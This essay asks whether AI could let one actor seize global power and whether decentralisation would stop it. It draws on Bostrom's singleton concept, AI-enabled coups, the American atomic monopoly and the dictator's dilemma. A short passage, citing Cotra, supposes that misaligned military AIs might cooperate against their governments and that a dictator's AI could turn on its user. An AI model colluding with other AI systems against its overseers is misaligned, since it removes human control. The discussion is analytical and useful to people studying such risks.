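# Whether advanced technology could let one actor seize global power, and whether decentralisation would prevent it

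## What seizing global power would require

Since the first atomic bombs, scientists, strategists and philosophers have argued over whether a new technology could let one person, company or state take control of the whole world. Today the technology at issue is usually artificial intelligence (AI). The argument is partly about whether the technology could give anyone a large enough advantage, and partly about how hard the world would be to take over. Many people know how the important machines work, messages travel by many routes, and many governments have their own armies. Some participants think this dispersal would defeat any attempt to seize global power, and others think advanced AI could overcome it.

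Nobody is close to ruling the world at present. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Power is much more concentrated within most states than among them, and the same overview says that almost six billion people live without free and fair elections. Even if rivalry between states stops any one of them from ruling the world, it may do nothing to protect people from those who rule their own state.

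Informed people disagree partly because they fear different things. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that building superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than all humans, with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks talk of an AI takeover is overblown and calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, fears both a loss of control to AI and one person, company or country becoming far too powerful, and he would rather see several AI efforts compete. More competitors would ease LeCun's worry but not Scher's, which they may make worse.

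The rest of the disagreement is about likelihood, and much of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term "singleton", which recurs in this literature. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

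The term "singleton" covers much more than a world dictatorship. A democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and helps to enforce could be one. A singleton could be as internally diverse as a liberal democracy. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that no single state dares to leave. Bostrom allowed that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

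His account of a bad singleton explains why the subject alarms people. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its rivals overtake it, its citizens emigrate, its neighbours may invade, and the example of better-run societies encourages reform. A singleton would face none of these outside pressures. With good enough surveillance it might also suppress every challenge from within, and then it could last forever.

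A single agency could govern the world without a small group controlling it. Bostrom (2017), in a paper on openness in AI development, observes that someone could want such an agency, called a singleton, and still oppose a small group's capture of the future. States might create a singleton by treaty. One could also arise through a seizure of global power, in which one actor takes control without the agreement of everyone else.

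The other term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014) summarises it in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the book, as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor could have this advantage without using it. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, may have come near such an advantage, but it did not use the bombs to take over the world.

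*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the opening essay of a series on how an actor might gain such an advantage, argues that the definition should include willingness to use it. Its example is a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might accept that outcome but a democracy never would, so the essay counts the weapon as an advantage only for the terrorists. Under its definition, an actor must have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. This usefully shows that domination might require little conquest, since an actor that could halt its rivals' technological progress would eventually become far more powerful than they are. But there is good reason to assess ability and will separately, because a single election or coup can transfer a weapon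 from a leader who would never use it to one who would.

### Three conditions

To seize global power, an actor has to gain a lead over its rivals, turn that lead into control over them, and keep that control. Stead and Hobbs describe nearly the same stages in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

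An attempt to seize global power can fail at gaining a lead, turning that lead into control, or keeping control. A company might build the best AI system in existence but gain no meaningful lead because two competitors match it four months later. A state might have far better AI than its enemy but be unable to control that enemy, whose missile submarines are still at sea. A conqueror might subdue every rival, but after his death his generals could divide the world among themselves.

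A technological lead is different from control, though people often conflate the two. Grace points out that AI systems might together outproduce all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different owners run different copies. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way. 80,000 Hours also concedes that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today. A coup in one country could therefore leave most of the world outside its leaders' control.

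In an exchange attached to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread from whoever has them first to everyone else, which makes it hard to turn a lead into control. The inventor usually sells or leases the technology, because it is worth more when more people use it, and the rest of the world then outpaces the inventor's small group in further research. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody. That would make it equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar effort, still a modest share of world output. A thousandfold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

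A commenter replied that the team would not need to outproduce the world if it could overpower the armies that matter or steal faster than others could produce. Christiano disagreed. He thought AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and that other people would be more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than to let it plunder theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he thought such a jump unlikely. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether anyone would gain such a lead.

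Seizing global power requires all three conditions, so opponents need to prevent only one. A hypothetical actor with an independent 50% chance of meeting each condition would succeed one time in eight. In practice the conditions are not independent, because a large enough lead makes control easier to get, and control over rivals' laboratories protects the lead. Opponents also have to stop every actor that tries, for as long as the technology exists.

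### Four meanings of decentralisation

"The world is too decentralised for that" can mean at least four things, and each is an obstacle at a different point.

Decentralisation can mean that many people hold the knowledge and the capability, which is supposed to prevent one actor from gaining the lead. For AI, that claim depends on how models are trained, run and released. Developers train a model with a program that adjusts a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on the training material. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Training and running such a model takes compute, or processing capacity, mostly in the form of specialised chips in data centres. A developer can keep the parameters on its own machines and sell access, which it can later cut off, or it can publish them. A model with published parameters is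 called an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, made the optimistic case for spreading AI in 2015, arguing that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have an AI superpower. Bostrom quotes the remark in his 2017 paper and partly agrees. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, and the race between them gets closer. He thought that compute was fairly widely distributed at the time, and that a small group was more likely to find a decisive idea than to monopolise the world's hardware.

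The hardware now looks less reassuring, because a few companies dominate it. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Although those three companies are rivals and not a single actor, someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the knowledge without the data centre, and therefore much less than an equal share of the capability.

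A different claim is that no one can shut off communication. This would mainly make it harder to keep control, because people who can talk freely can compare grievances, learn of revolts elsewhere and organise their own. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that surveillance and lie detection could help a singleton form, while cryptography could hinder the kind that depends on strong central control. But open communication may not be enough. 80,000 Hours describes people who come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, even though no one blocks their messages. LeCun has a similar concern about central control, since he expects AI to mediate people's whole "information diet".

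Others have in mind the division of weapons and wealth among states, which is supposed to stop the leading state from turning its lead into control. The strongest example is the second strike, nuclear retaliation by a country that has already been attacked. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an attacker could overcome this deterrent only by killing or paralysing the leaders who would order the strike, destroying the weapons before anyone fired them, or protecting its own population so well that retaliation no longer mattered. This barrier protects governments from each other, but it doesn't protect a population from its own government.

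That protection has to come from a ruler's need for other people. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and that ordinary people have had bargaining power through their labour, purchases and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the stronger claim that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. If so, this need makes it harder both to gain control and to keep it.

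The need for cooperation differs from the other barriers because AI could weaken it without anyone pulling ahead. If every government had equally good AI, no state would have a lead, but each ruler could still replace soldiers, police and clerks with machines. Spreading AI among states can remove a lead, but it would not stop rulers from doing this. This is why writers on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power by using AI for work that once took many willing supporters, treat the danger as separate from the race between countries.

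### Who might try

The actor could be a head of state, a company leader, a state acting as a whole, or a coalition, and each would start with a different requirement partly met. A leading AI company may have the most advanced technology, but it has no army. A head of state has an army but may lack both the best AI and subordinates who would obey an illegal order. A state can dominate others while remaining a democracy itself. A coalition can pool its members' resources, but its control would then depend on the members staying together. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* mentions an enforceable treaty for a joint AI project, a "CERN for AI", which could give the participating countries' collective leadership a decisive advantage without any fighting.

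In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader come to about 8%.

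These are guesses, some of them calculated with a simple model whose inputs are also guesses, so the 23% deserves little weight. But the ranking rests on a checkable claim that a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, takes the company's chances more seriously, especially if AI systems begin to improve AI so fast that a small lead grows into a large one. She writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are currently within a few months of each other.

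Democracies are also among the actors that might seize global power. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants them to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. According to The Decoder, his main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button".

In all these cases people give the orders and AI systems carry them out. In an AI takeover, a system pursues goals that nobody meant to give it. The dispute over decentralisation is mostly about human rulers, but both dangers arise when AI systems do the fighting. Cotra expects that every military will eventually depend on AI to defend it against everyone else's AI. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, she argues, they might cooperate against both governments, and dividing weapons between the two countries would then protect neither. On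 a smaller scale, a would-be dictator's AI might also turn on its user, and 80,000 Hours suggests that this fear could make people less willing to attempt a power grab with AI. It also gives them a reason to keep human soldiers, even though humans can refuse orders.

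## 1945–1949: the American atomic monopoly

Nobody has held a lead in AI large enough to show what its owner would do with it. The nearest historical test is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. One aircraft carrying an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but the United States did not take over the world, and it failed to keep the weapon to itself. The lessons of this case depend on how strong the monopoly was and why American leaders made so little use of it.

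### How strong the monopoly was

Hardly anyone knew at the time how many bombs the United States had. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a few officials could say whether the country had five, fifty or five hundred. The Department of Energy (1993) eventually released official figures. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the American environmental group NRDC, gives higher figures. The Soviet estimates below come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP.

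| Year | US bombs (Department of Energy) | US bombs (NRDC) | Soviet bombs (CNDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. By the official count, the stockpile did not reach the minimum until 1949.

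The bombs were also hard to deliver. They were so heavy that only the largest bombers could carry them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012). The historian David Rosenberg found that through 1948 the air force had only about thirty B-29 bombers modified to carry them, all in one unit in New Mexico, and that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble a single bomb. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, President Truman sent B-29s to Europe to signal that he would defend it with atomic weapons, but those aircraft had not been modified to carry them.

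American planners did not expect such a force to win a war by itself. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight (Gentile, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, 2000). The war plan the chiefs approved that December assumed the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe anyway. The Allies expected to hold Britain and North Africa and then fight their way back, as they had against Germany (Holloway, *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*). The fragmentary Soviet evidence suggests that planners in Moscow imagined much the same war.

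The United States therefore had a lead but probably not a decisive strategic advantage, at least before 1949. The bomb also gave it little control through diplomacy. American negotiators hoped the bomb would make Stalin more pliable at the London conference of foreign ministers in September 1945, but he became more stubborn because he feared that any concession would invite further pressure. Holloway thinks the monopoly made Soviet leaders more careful to avoid war and less willing to compromise on anything else.

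### How the monopoly ended

American intelligence expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In October 1946 the Central Intelligence Group, which became the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) a year later, estimated that the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA's analysts thought the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that they repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan. An American weather plane collected radioactive traces on 3 September, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

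The analysts' biggest mistake was to believe that the United States and Britain had crippled the Soviet programme by buying up the high-grade uranium ore outside the Soviet Union and restricting exports of equipment. Soviet engineers were using ore that often contained only 1 or 2% uranium, some of it from deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about. The analysts knew that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was making 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal, and that the whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. But they trusted prewar geological surveys more. The American attempt to control the supply of uranium did handicap the Soviet programme, but in Washington it mainly created false confidence.

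Espionage helped the Soviet Union too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, and other spies passed on details of the design. Lobner writes in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test* that the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents and citing Holloway's research, estimates that spying saved a year or two. By that estimate, the test would have come between the summers of 1950 and 1951 without spies, still two to three years before the CIA's most probable date. Soviet designers tested a bomb of their own design in September 1951, which fits the estimate, though by then they had also learned from building the first one.

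So theft accounts for at most about half of the CIA's error of nearly four years. Steury lists other help that the analysts left out of their timetable, including captured German scientists, information the Americans had published, and the knowledge that a bomb could work. No security system could have kept that last fact secret once the United States had used the weapon.

The United States kept its lead after it lost the monopoly. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, and Burr reports that it had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, which draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, extends the period in which only the United States had a practical atomic force into the mid-1950s. An explanation of American restraint therefore has to cover roughly a decade, and the shortage of bombs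 was easing for most of that time.

### What people proposed to do with it

The American government offered to end the monopoly by agreement. On 14 June 1946 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission for an international authority to control atomic energy everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Such an authority would have been something like a singleton created by treaty, though only for atomic weapons.

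Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards, and the veto would stay. Baruch's plan would have subjected the Soviet Union to inspection while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Moscow also had reason to expect the United States and its friends to outvote it in any body without a veto. The commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them.

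More flexible diplomacy might have helped. Time reported during the negotiations that Baruch treated the slightest suggested change as an outrage and gave Gromyko three days to agree. In the IAEA Bulletin (1986), a scientific adviser to the French delegation recalled a 1947 Soviet proposal that closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thought early agreement on such a treaty could have slowed the arms race or even prevented it.

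But probably no wording of the Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* discusses documents showing that in November 1946 he approved a call for permanent international inspection, which made the Soviet position look more reasonable while work on the bomb continued. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his.

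The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. He believed that only a world government with overwhelming force could prevent an atomic war that would destroy civilisation. He proposed that the Western powers form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join, and threaten war if it refused. In a speech of December 1947 he predicted that Moscow would probably give way. If it did not, he said, the world might survive a war fought soon and "emerge with a single government such as the world needs".

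Scholars still disagree about whether Bertrand Russell advocated preventive war, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for war from making a threat that the speaker expects to succeed, and finds only the threat in Russell's public statements up to 1947. In a letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that only an American war for world empire could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. By May 1948 he was writing privately that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* defends him on grounds similar to Perkins's, and contrasts him with Albert Einstein, who was willing to found a world government without the Soviet Union if necessary and to keep inviting it to join.

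The distinction matters for judging Russell, but it would have meant little if Stalin had refused. Russell said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He also overestimated the weapon. When he gave his speech, the United States had 13 bombs by the official count, and its planners expected to lose most of Europe at the start of a long war.

Several senior American officers favoured a preventive attack. According to Gentile, a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll reported in December 1947 that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that the country should be ready to use them before an enemy could strike. The Joint Chiefs did not argue against this, but they considered the question political and sent the report to the White House with the relevant passages in brackets. In August 1950 the Secretary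 of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a willingness to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Shortly afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief removed him from his post.

Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89), on how American strategists viewed their shrinking lead, found that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly widespread until 1954. In a September 1953 memorandum, President Dwight Eisenhower, Truman's successor, wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. Yet he also dismissed the idea, in a remark quoted in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, saying "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". Neither president made preventive war his policy.

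### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs is the best-documented reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949. It cannot explain why the United States still did not attack after its official count reached 841 in 1952, against a Soviet stockpile of perhaps 50. The shortage was also partly a choice, since the government built up its arsenal slowly at first. A regime bent on conquest would probably have put far more of its economy into bombs and bombers from 1945. Scarcity would be a weaker restraint on an actor that could multiply its technology quickly. AI software costs little to copy, although each running copy needs chips.

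The Red Army was a more durable obstacle. Even after losing its cities, the Soviet Union could have occupied Western Europe. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a secret review of American strategy, estimated that an atomic attack alone would not force the Soviet leaders to surrender and would leave them able to dominate most of Eurasia. The threat of occupation provided some of the deterrence that nuclear retaliation provided later. But it worked because Americans cared what happened to Western Europe. An aggressor without allies could have ignored it, as could one with a weapon that disabled armies before they moved.

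Moral and domestic limits are harder to measure. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile is somewhat suspicious of this, because Truman was applying later ideas about deterrence to years when his planners were mostly thinking about how to win. Evidence from the time is better. *NSC 68* described unprovoked attack as generally unacceptable to Americans, and Anderson lost his job for recommending it. During the Korean War, America's allies strongly opposed any use of the bomb, and in December 1950 the British prime minister flew to Washington for reassurance after a careless remark by Truman.

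These scruples applied mainly to starting a war. The same president had ordered the atomic bombing of two Japanese cities, and American war planners in the late 1940s counted civilian suffering as a bonus. An economist writing in Mint in September 2026 notes that atomic bombs were used in war only during the monopoly, and argues that restraint took hold only after rivals had the weapon. But in the four years after Nagasaki, the United States had no atomic rival and still used no atomic bombs in war. The great powers were at peace in those years, however, so this is weak evidence of how the United States would have fought a major war.

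A dictator with the same monopoly would have faced no voters, no free press and far weaker allies. A less bloody weapon might also have tempted a democracy. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's account, describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone. Eisenhower's remark that there weren't enough bulldozers to clear the bodies after a nuclear war would not apply to such a state.

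Uncertainty about how long the monopoly would last could have pushed American leaders toward either attacking or waiting. A leader who believes a rival is four years behind can put off deciding whether to attack, and the CIA's forecasts gave Truman good reason to do so. Russell, who thought only a year or two remained, felt pressure to act soon. If Truman had known the date of the Soviet test, the officers who wanted to attack would have had a stronger case, though he had too few bombs to attack with much confidence. The same uncertainty could be more dangerous in AI, because a company or government that expects to lose its lead within months has little time to wait.

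### Leaks and restraint

People who doubt that anyone could seize global power can point out that the American monopoly did not last. Secrecy, control of uranium ore and export restrictions together preserved it for four years, and without the spies they might have preserved it for five or six. This is good evidence that a large state with capable scientists can copy a weapon once it knows the weapon works, but it is weak evidence about how fast other technologies spread or whether smaller countries can keep up. The Soviet bomb also ended the monopoly only because the United States had not used those four years to destroy the laboratories that were building it.

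That restraint was contingent, because most of the reasons for it would not have bound a different government or the owner of a better weapon. Still, it was not a fluke, since two presidents from different parties turned down preventive war while the American stockpile grew from a few bombs to more than a thousand. But scarcity, the Red Army, public opinion and the hope of having more time all favoured restraint for much of the period, and a single case cannot show which of them were necessary. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians accept uncertainty and distrust general lessons, which frustrates policymakers who want them. The monopoly shows that a state can hold such a lead without trying to rule the world and that a determined rival can catch up, but not how likely either is to happen again.

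## 1945–1991: the argument that dictators cannot control communication

While American officials argued over what to do with the atomic bomb, other people worried that a ruler could hold power without one. If a government could listen to every conversation and decide what everyone read, its subjects might never be able to organise against it. The best-known version of this fear is George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, published in June 1949, less than three months before the first Soviet atomic test. Its Party members live with telescreens, televisions that they cannot switch off and that the police can use to watch and listen to them. They never know when the police are watching, so they have to behave as if someone always is. Orwell's regime shares the world with two others of the same kind. None of the three can conquer the rest, and their rivalry does not help the people living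 under them.

Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski made a similar point in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), which listed a nearly complete monopoly of mass communication as one of six features of totalitarian regimes. The others were an official ideology, a single party, a terroristic police, a monopoly of weapons and central direction of the economy. For decades nobody overthrew such a regime from inside. The American diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick observed that before 1989 no Marxist-Leninist state had fallen to its own army or to a split in its ranks, as quoted in *The Twilight of Sovereignty* (1992) by the former Citicorp chairman Walter Wriston.

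### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Economists had been arguing since 1920 about whether a central authority could run even an economy. Ludwig von Mises held that if machines and materials were not privately owned and traded, they would have no market prices, and planners could not tell cheap production methods from expensive ones. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them during shortages and lowering them during surpluses. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) recounts this exchange and points out that Lange's proposal was already a kind of algorithm.

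Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no planner has all the information needed to find the best use of resources. With all of it, he wrote, the problem would be one of pure logic, but it exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot give a central planner this knowledge, because they lump together things whose differences in location and quality may matter for a decision. The facts also change every day. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

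That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, its price rises and its users economise without knowing which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise as well. Tens of thousands of people respond sensibly to an event that only a handful of them have heard of.

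Lange thought computers had made this argument obsolete. In "The Computer and the Market", an essay published in 1967, he wrote that planners could now put the equations into a machine and have the answer in less than a second. Soviet scientists had similar hopes. In October 1961 the Academy of Sciences published a volume called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, just in time for a Party congress. Gerovitch (2008) describes the proposals that followed for a national computer network, which the Soviet Union never built, and how these apparently technical plans became disputes about information and power.

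A faster computer does not answer Hayek if nobody can supply the data it needs. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) stresses that he described a limit on what a centre can know, not just inefficiency, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a central authority cannot obtain knowledge of time and place even in principle. That is too strong as a claim about all such knowledge, since companies now log idle machines and half-empty ships in databases. Other parts of the problem are harder for a computer. People often don't know what they would give up for something until they have to choose, and nobody can report a cheaper production method before someone has discovered it. People may also have reason to lie. For example, a Soviet factory manager who revealed how much his plant could really produce was likely to get a higher target the next year. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational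 Planning* compares central and dispersed planning in simulation, but it says that it does not yet give the planners a common problem of discovery, so it leaves Hayek's best point untested.

Even if Hayek was right, his argument shows only that central planning wastes resources, not that a dictator must lose power. The Soviet Union planned its economy for about six decades. A dictator can also leave production decisions to managers and markets while keeping control of the army and police. Hayek also assumed that the "man on the spot" is a separate person, whose knowledge the central planner can use only with his cooperation. A ruler who controlled an AI system in every workshop could have those systems make the local decisions instead.

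### The dictator's dilemma

In the 1980s several Americans joined this economic argument to one about communication. George Shultz, in *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, a speech he gave in Paris in early 1986 as Secretary of State, told his audience that communist governments faced "an agonizing choice". They could open their societies enough to keep up with new technology, or they could fall even further behind the West. Writers later called this the dictator's dilemma. It has three premises and a conclusion:

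1. A dictator can stay in power only by controlling the information that reaches his subjects and passes between them.
2. A modern economy can keep growing only if large numbers of people freely use computers, telephones, copiers and databases.
3. A ruler cannot admit the useful messages and keep out the subversive ones, because both travel through the same machines.
4. He must therefore lose either growth or control.

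As evidence for the first premise, Shultz pointed out that most communist governments kept photocopiers and mimeographs locked up, and that Muscovites were paying up to 300 roubles ($450) for a smuggled videotape. Wriston supported the second by arguing that science increasingly depended on access to huge databases in distant places. A government that limited this access to a few trusted scientists would slow its own research, but one that opened it to many would weaken its control. He thought technology had reversed Orwell's vision, because citizens could now hear what their rulers were doing.

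The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool was more careful about the third premise. Reason's *Liberating Electronics*, a review of his *Technologies of Freedom* (1983), sums up his view as freedom helps technology advance and regulation hinders it. But Pool also thought the effect on freedom depended on who owned the equipment. Printing presses and small computers favour freedom because many people can have one, whereas large networks run by a few organisations make central control easier. So the spread of computers does not by itself support the third premise, since a country could have millions of them and still send every message through a handful of exchanges.

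Wriston's reasoning shows that the third premise depended on how much labour it took to read messages. He thought governments would struggle to regulate data because they would need an enormous system to decode and read it, the electronic equivalent of steaming open everyone's letters. That was a reasonable objection in 1992, when reading so much would have taken huge numbers of clerks, but computers reduce the labour required, and states later learned to filter the internet.

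Governments also had subtler tools than bans. Wriston cites Pool's finding that many states that owned their telegraph systems offered newspapers very low rates, at a loss, to keep the papers' goodwill and gain some leverage over them. In *Cyberocracy Is Coming* (1992), David Ronfeldt warned that the information revolution could produce new forms of totalitarian as well as democratic government. Businesses were already finding that computers let top managers run complex operations without relying heavily on middle managers, and he noted that this could widen control from the top. This fear was not new, and a participant in a discussion published by the National Academies mentioned people who had expected information technology to make repression more effective, much as in Orwell's novel.

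The phrase "dictator's dilemma" has a second meaning, which comes from the political economist Ronald Wintrobe and differs from Shultz's concern with what a dictator's subjects might learn. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) explains that in Wintrobe's version, repression leads people to hide their discontent, so the dictator knows less about it, which can leave him less secure.

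### How a small leak could start a revolt

In "Now Out of Never" (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained why East European communist regimes that had looked solid for forty years collapsed within weeks. He argued that many people privately opposed communist rule but feared the consequences of saying so, and that by hiding their opposition they also hid it from each other. Joining a protest is safer when many others have already joined, so each person has a threshold, the amount of open opposition they must see before they will take part. The threshold is lower for people who hate the regime more or fear punishment less.

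In a version of Kuran's example, each of a town's ten residents will protest once enough others do. Their thresholds, counted in other protesters, are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person protests regardless, but everyone else needs to see at least two protesters, so nobody joins. Then a foreign radio station reports that police in the next town let some demonstrators go home, and one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly braver, so her threshold drops to 1. She joins, and two protesters are enough to bring out the other person with a threshold of 2. The third protester brings out the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until everyone is protesting except the person with a threshold of 10.

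Suppose the broadcast had never happened, and instead the five most timid people had become so angry that their thresholds all fell to 3. Discontent would have risen far more, but there would still be only one protester, and the police and the opposition would think nothing had changed. This is why, according to the theory, revolutions are hard to foresee. Kuran cited a survey taken in East Germany after the revolution, in which 76% of respondents said it had taken them completely by surprise and only 5% said they had expected it.

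The broadcast in this example changed what one person thought would happen to her if she protested, without persuading anyone that the government was bad. After that, seeing other protesters was enough for more people to join. A censor who blocks criticism of the government but lets through news of a successful protest would not prevent this.

Rulers can use the same arithmetic. If the police had arrested the second protester before anyone saw her, the other eight would have stayed at home. More accurate information can also protect a regime that really is strong. *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes* (Chris Edmond, 2007) models a government that pays for propaganda to make itself look harder to overthrow. Citizens who know its motives may still misjudge how much it has exaggerated. Once their information is accurate enough, the regime is more likely to survive.

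Kuran's theory is difficult to test because nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand. Afterwards, one can always explain a revolt by saying they were close together, or a quiet year by saying there was a gap. Still, events in Leipzig in 1989 looked much as the theory predicts. Several thousand people joined the Monday demonstrations in late September. On 9 October about 70,000 marched and the security forces did not shoot. Within a month the crowds were in the hundreds of thousands.

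### Copiers, jamming and samizdat

Soviet leaders behaved as if they believed the first premise of the dilemma. According to *Moths to the Flame*, a popular book on computers and power, it was a crime for a private person to own a copying machine. From the late 1940s the state also jammed Western radio stations by broadcasting noise on their frequencies. Wriston reports that Soviet officials justified this with a 1936 League of Nations convention meant to stop Nazi propaganda. They relaxed the jamming when relations with the West improved and resumed it in crises, such as the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the strikes in Poland in 1980. They stopped jamming in 1987 and 1988.

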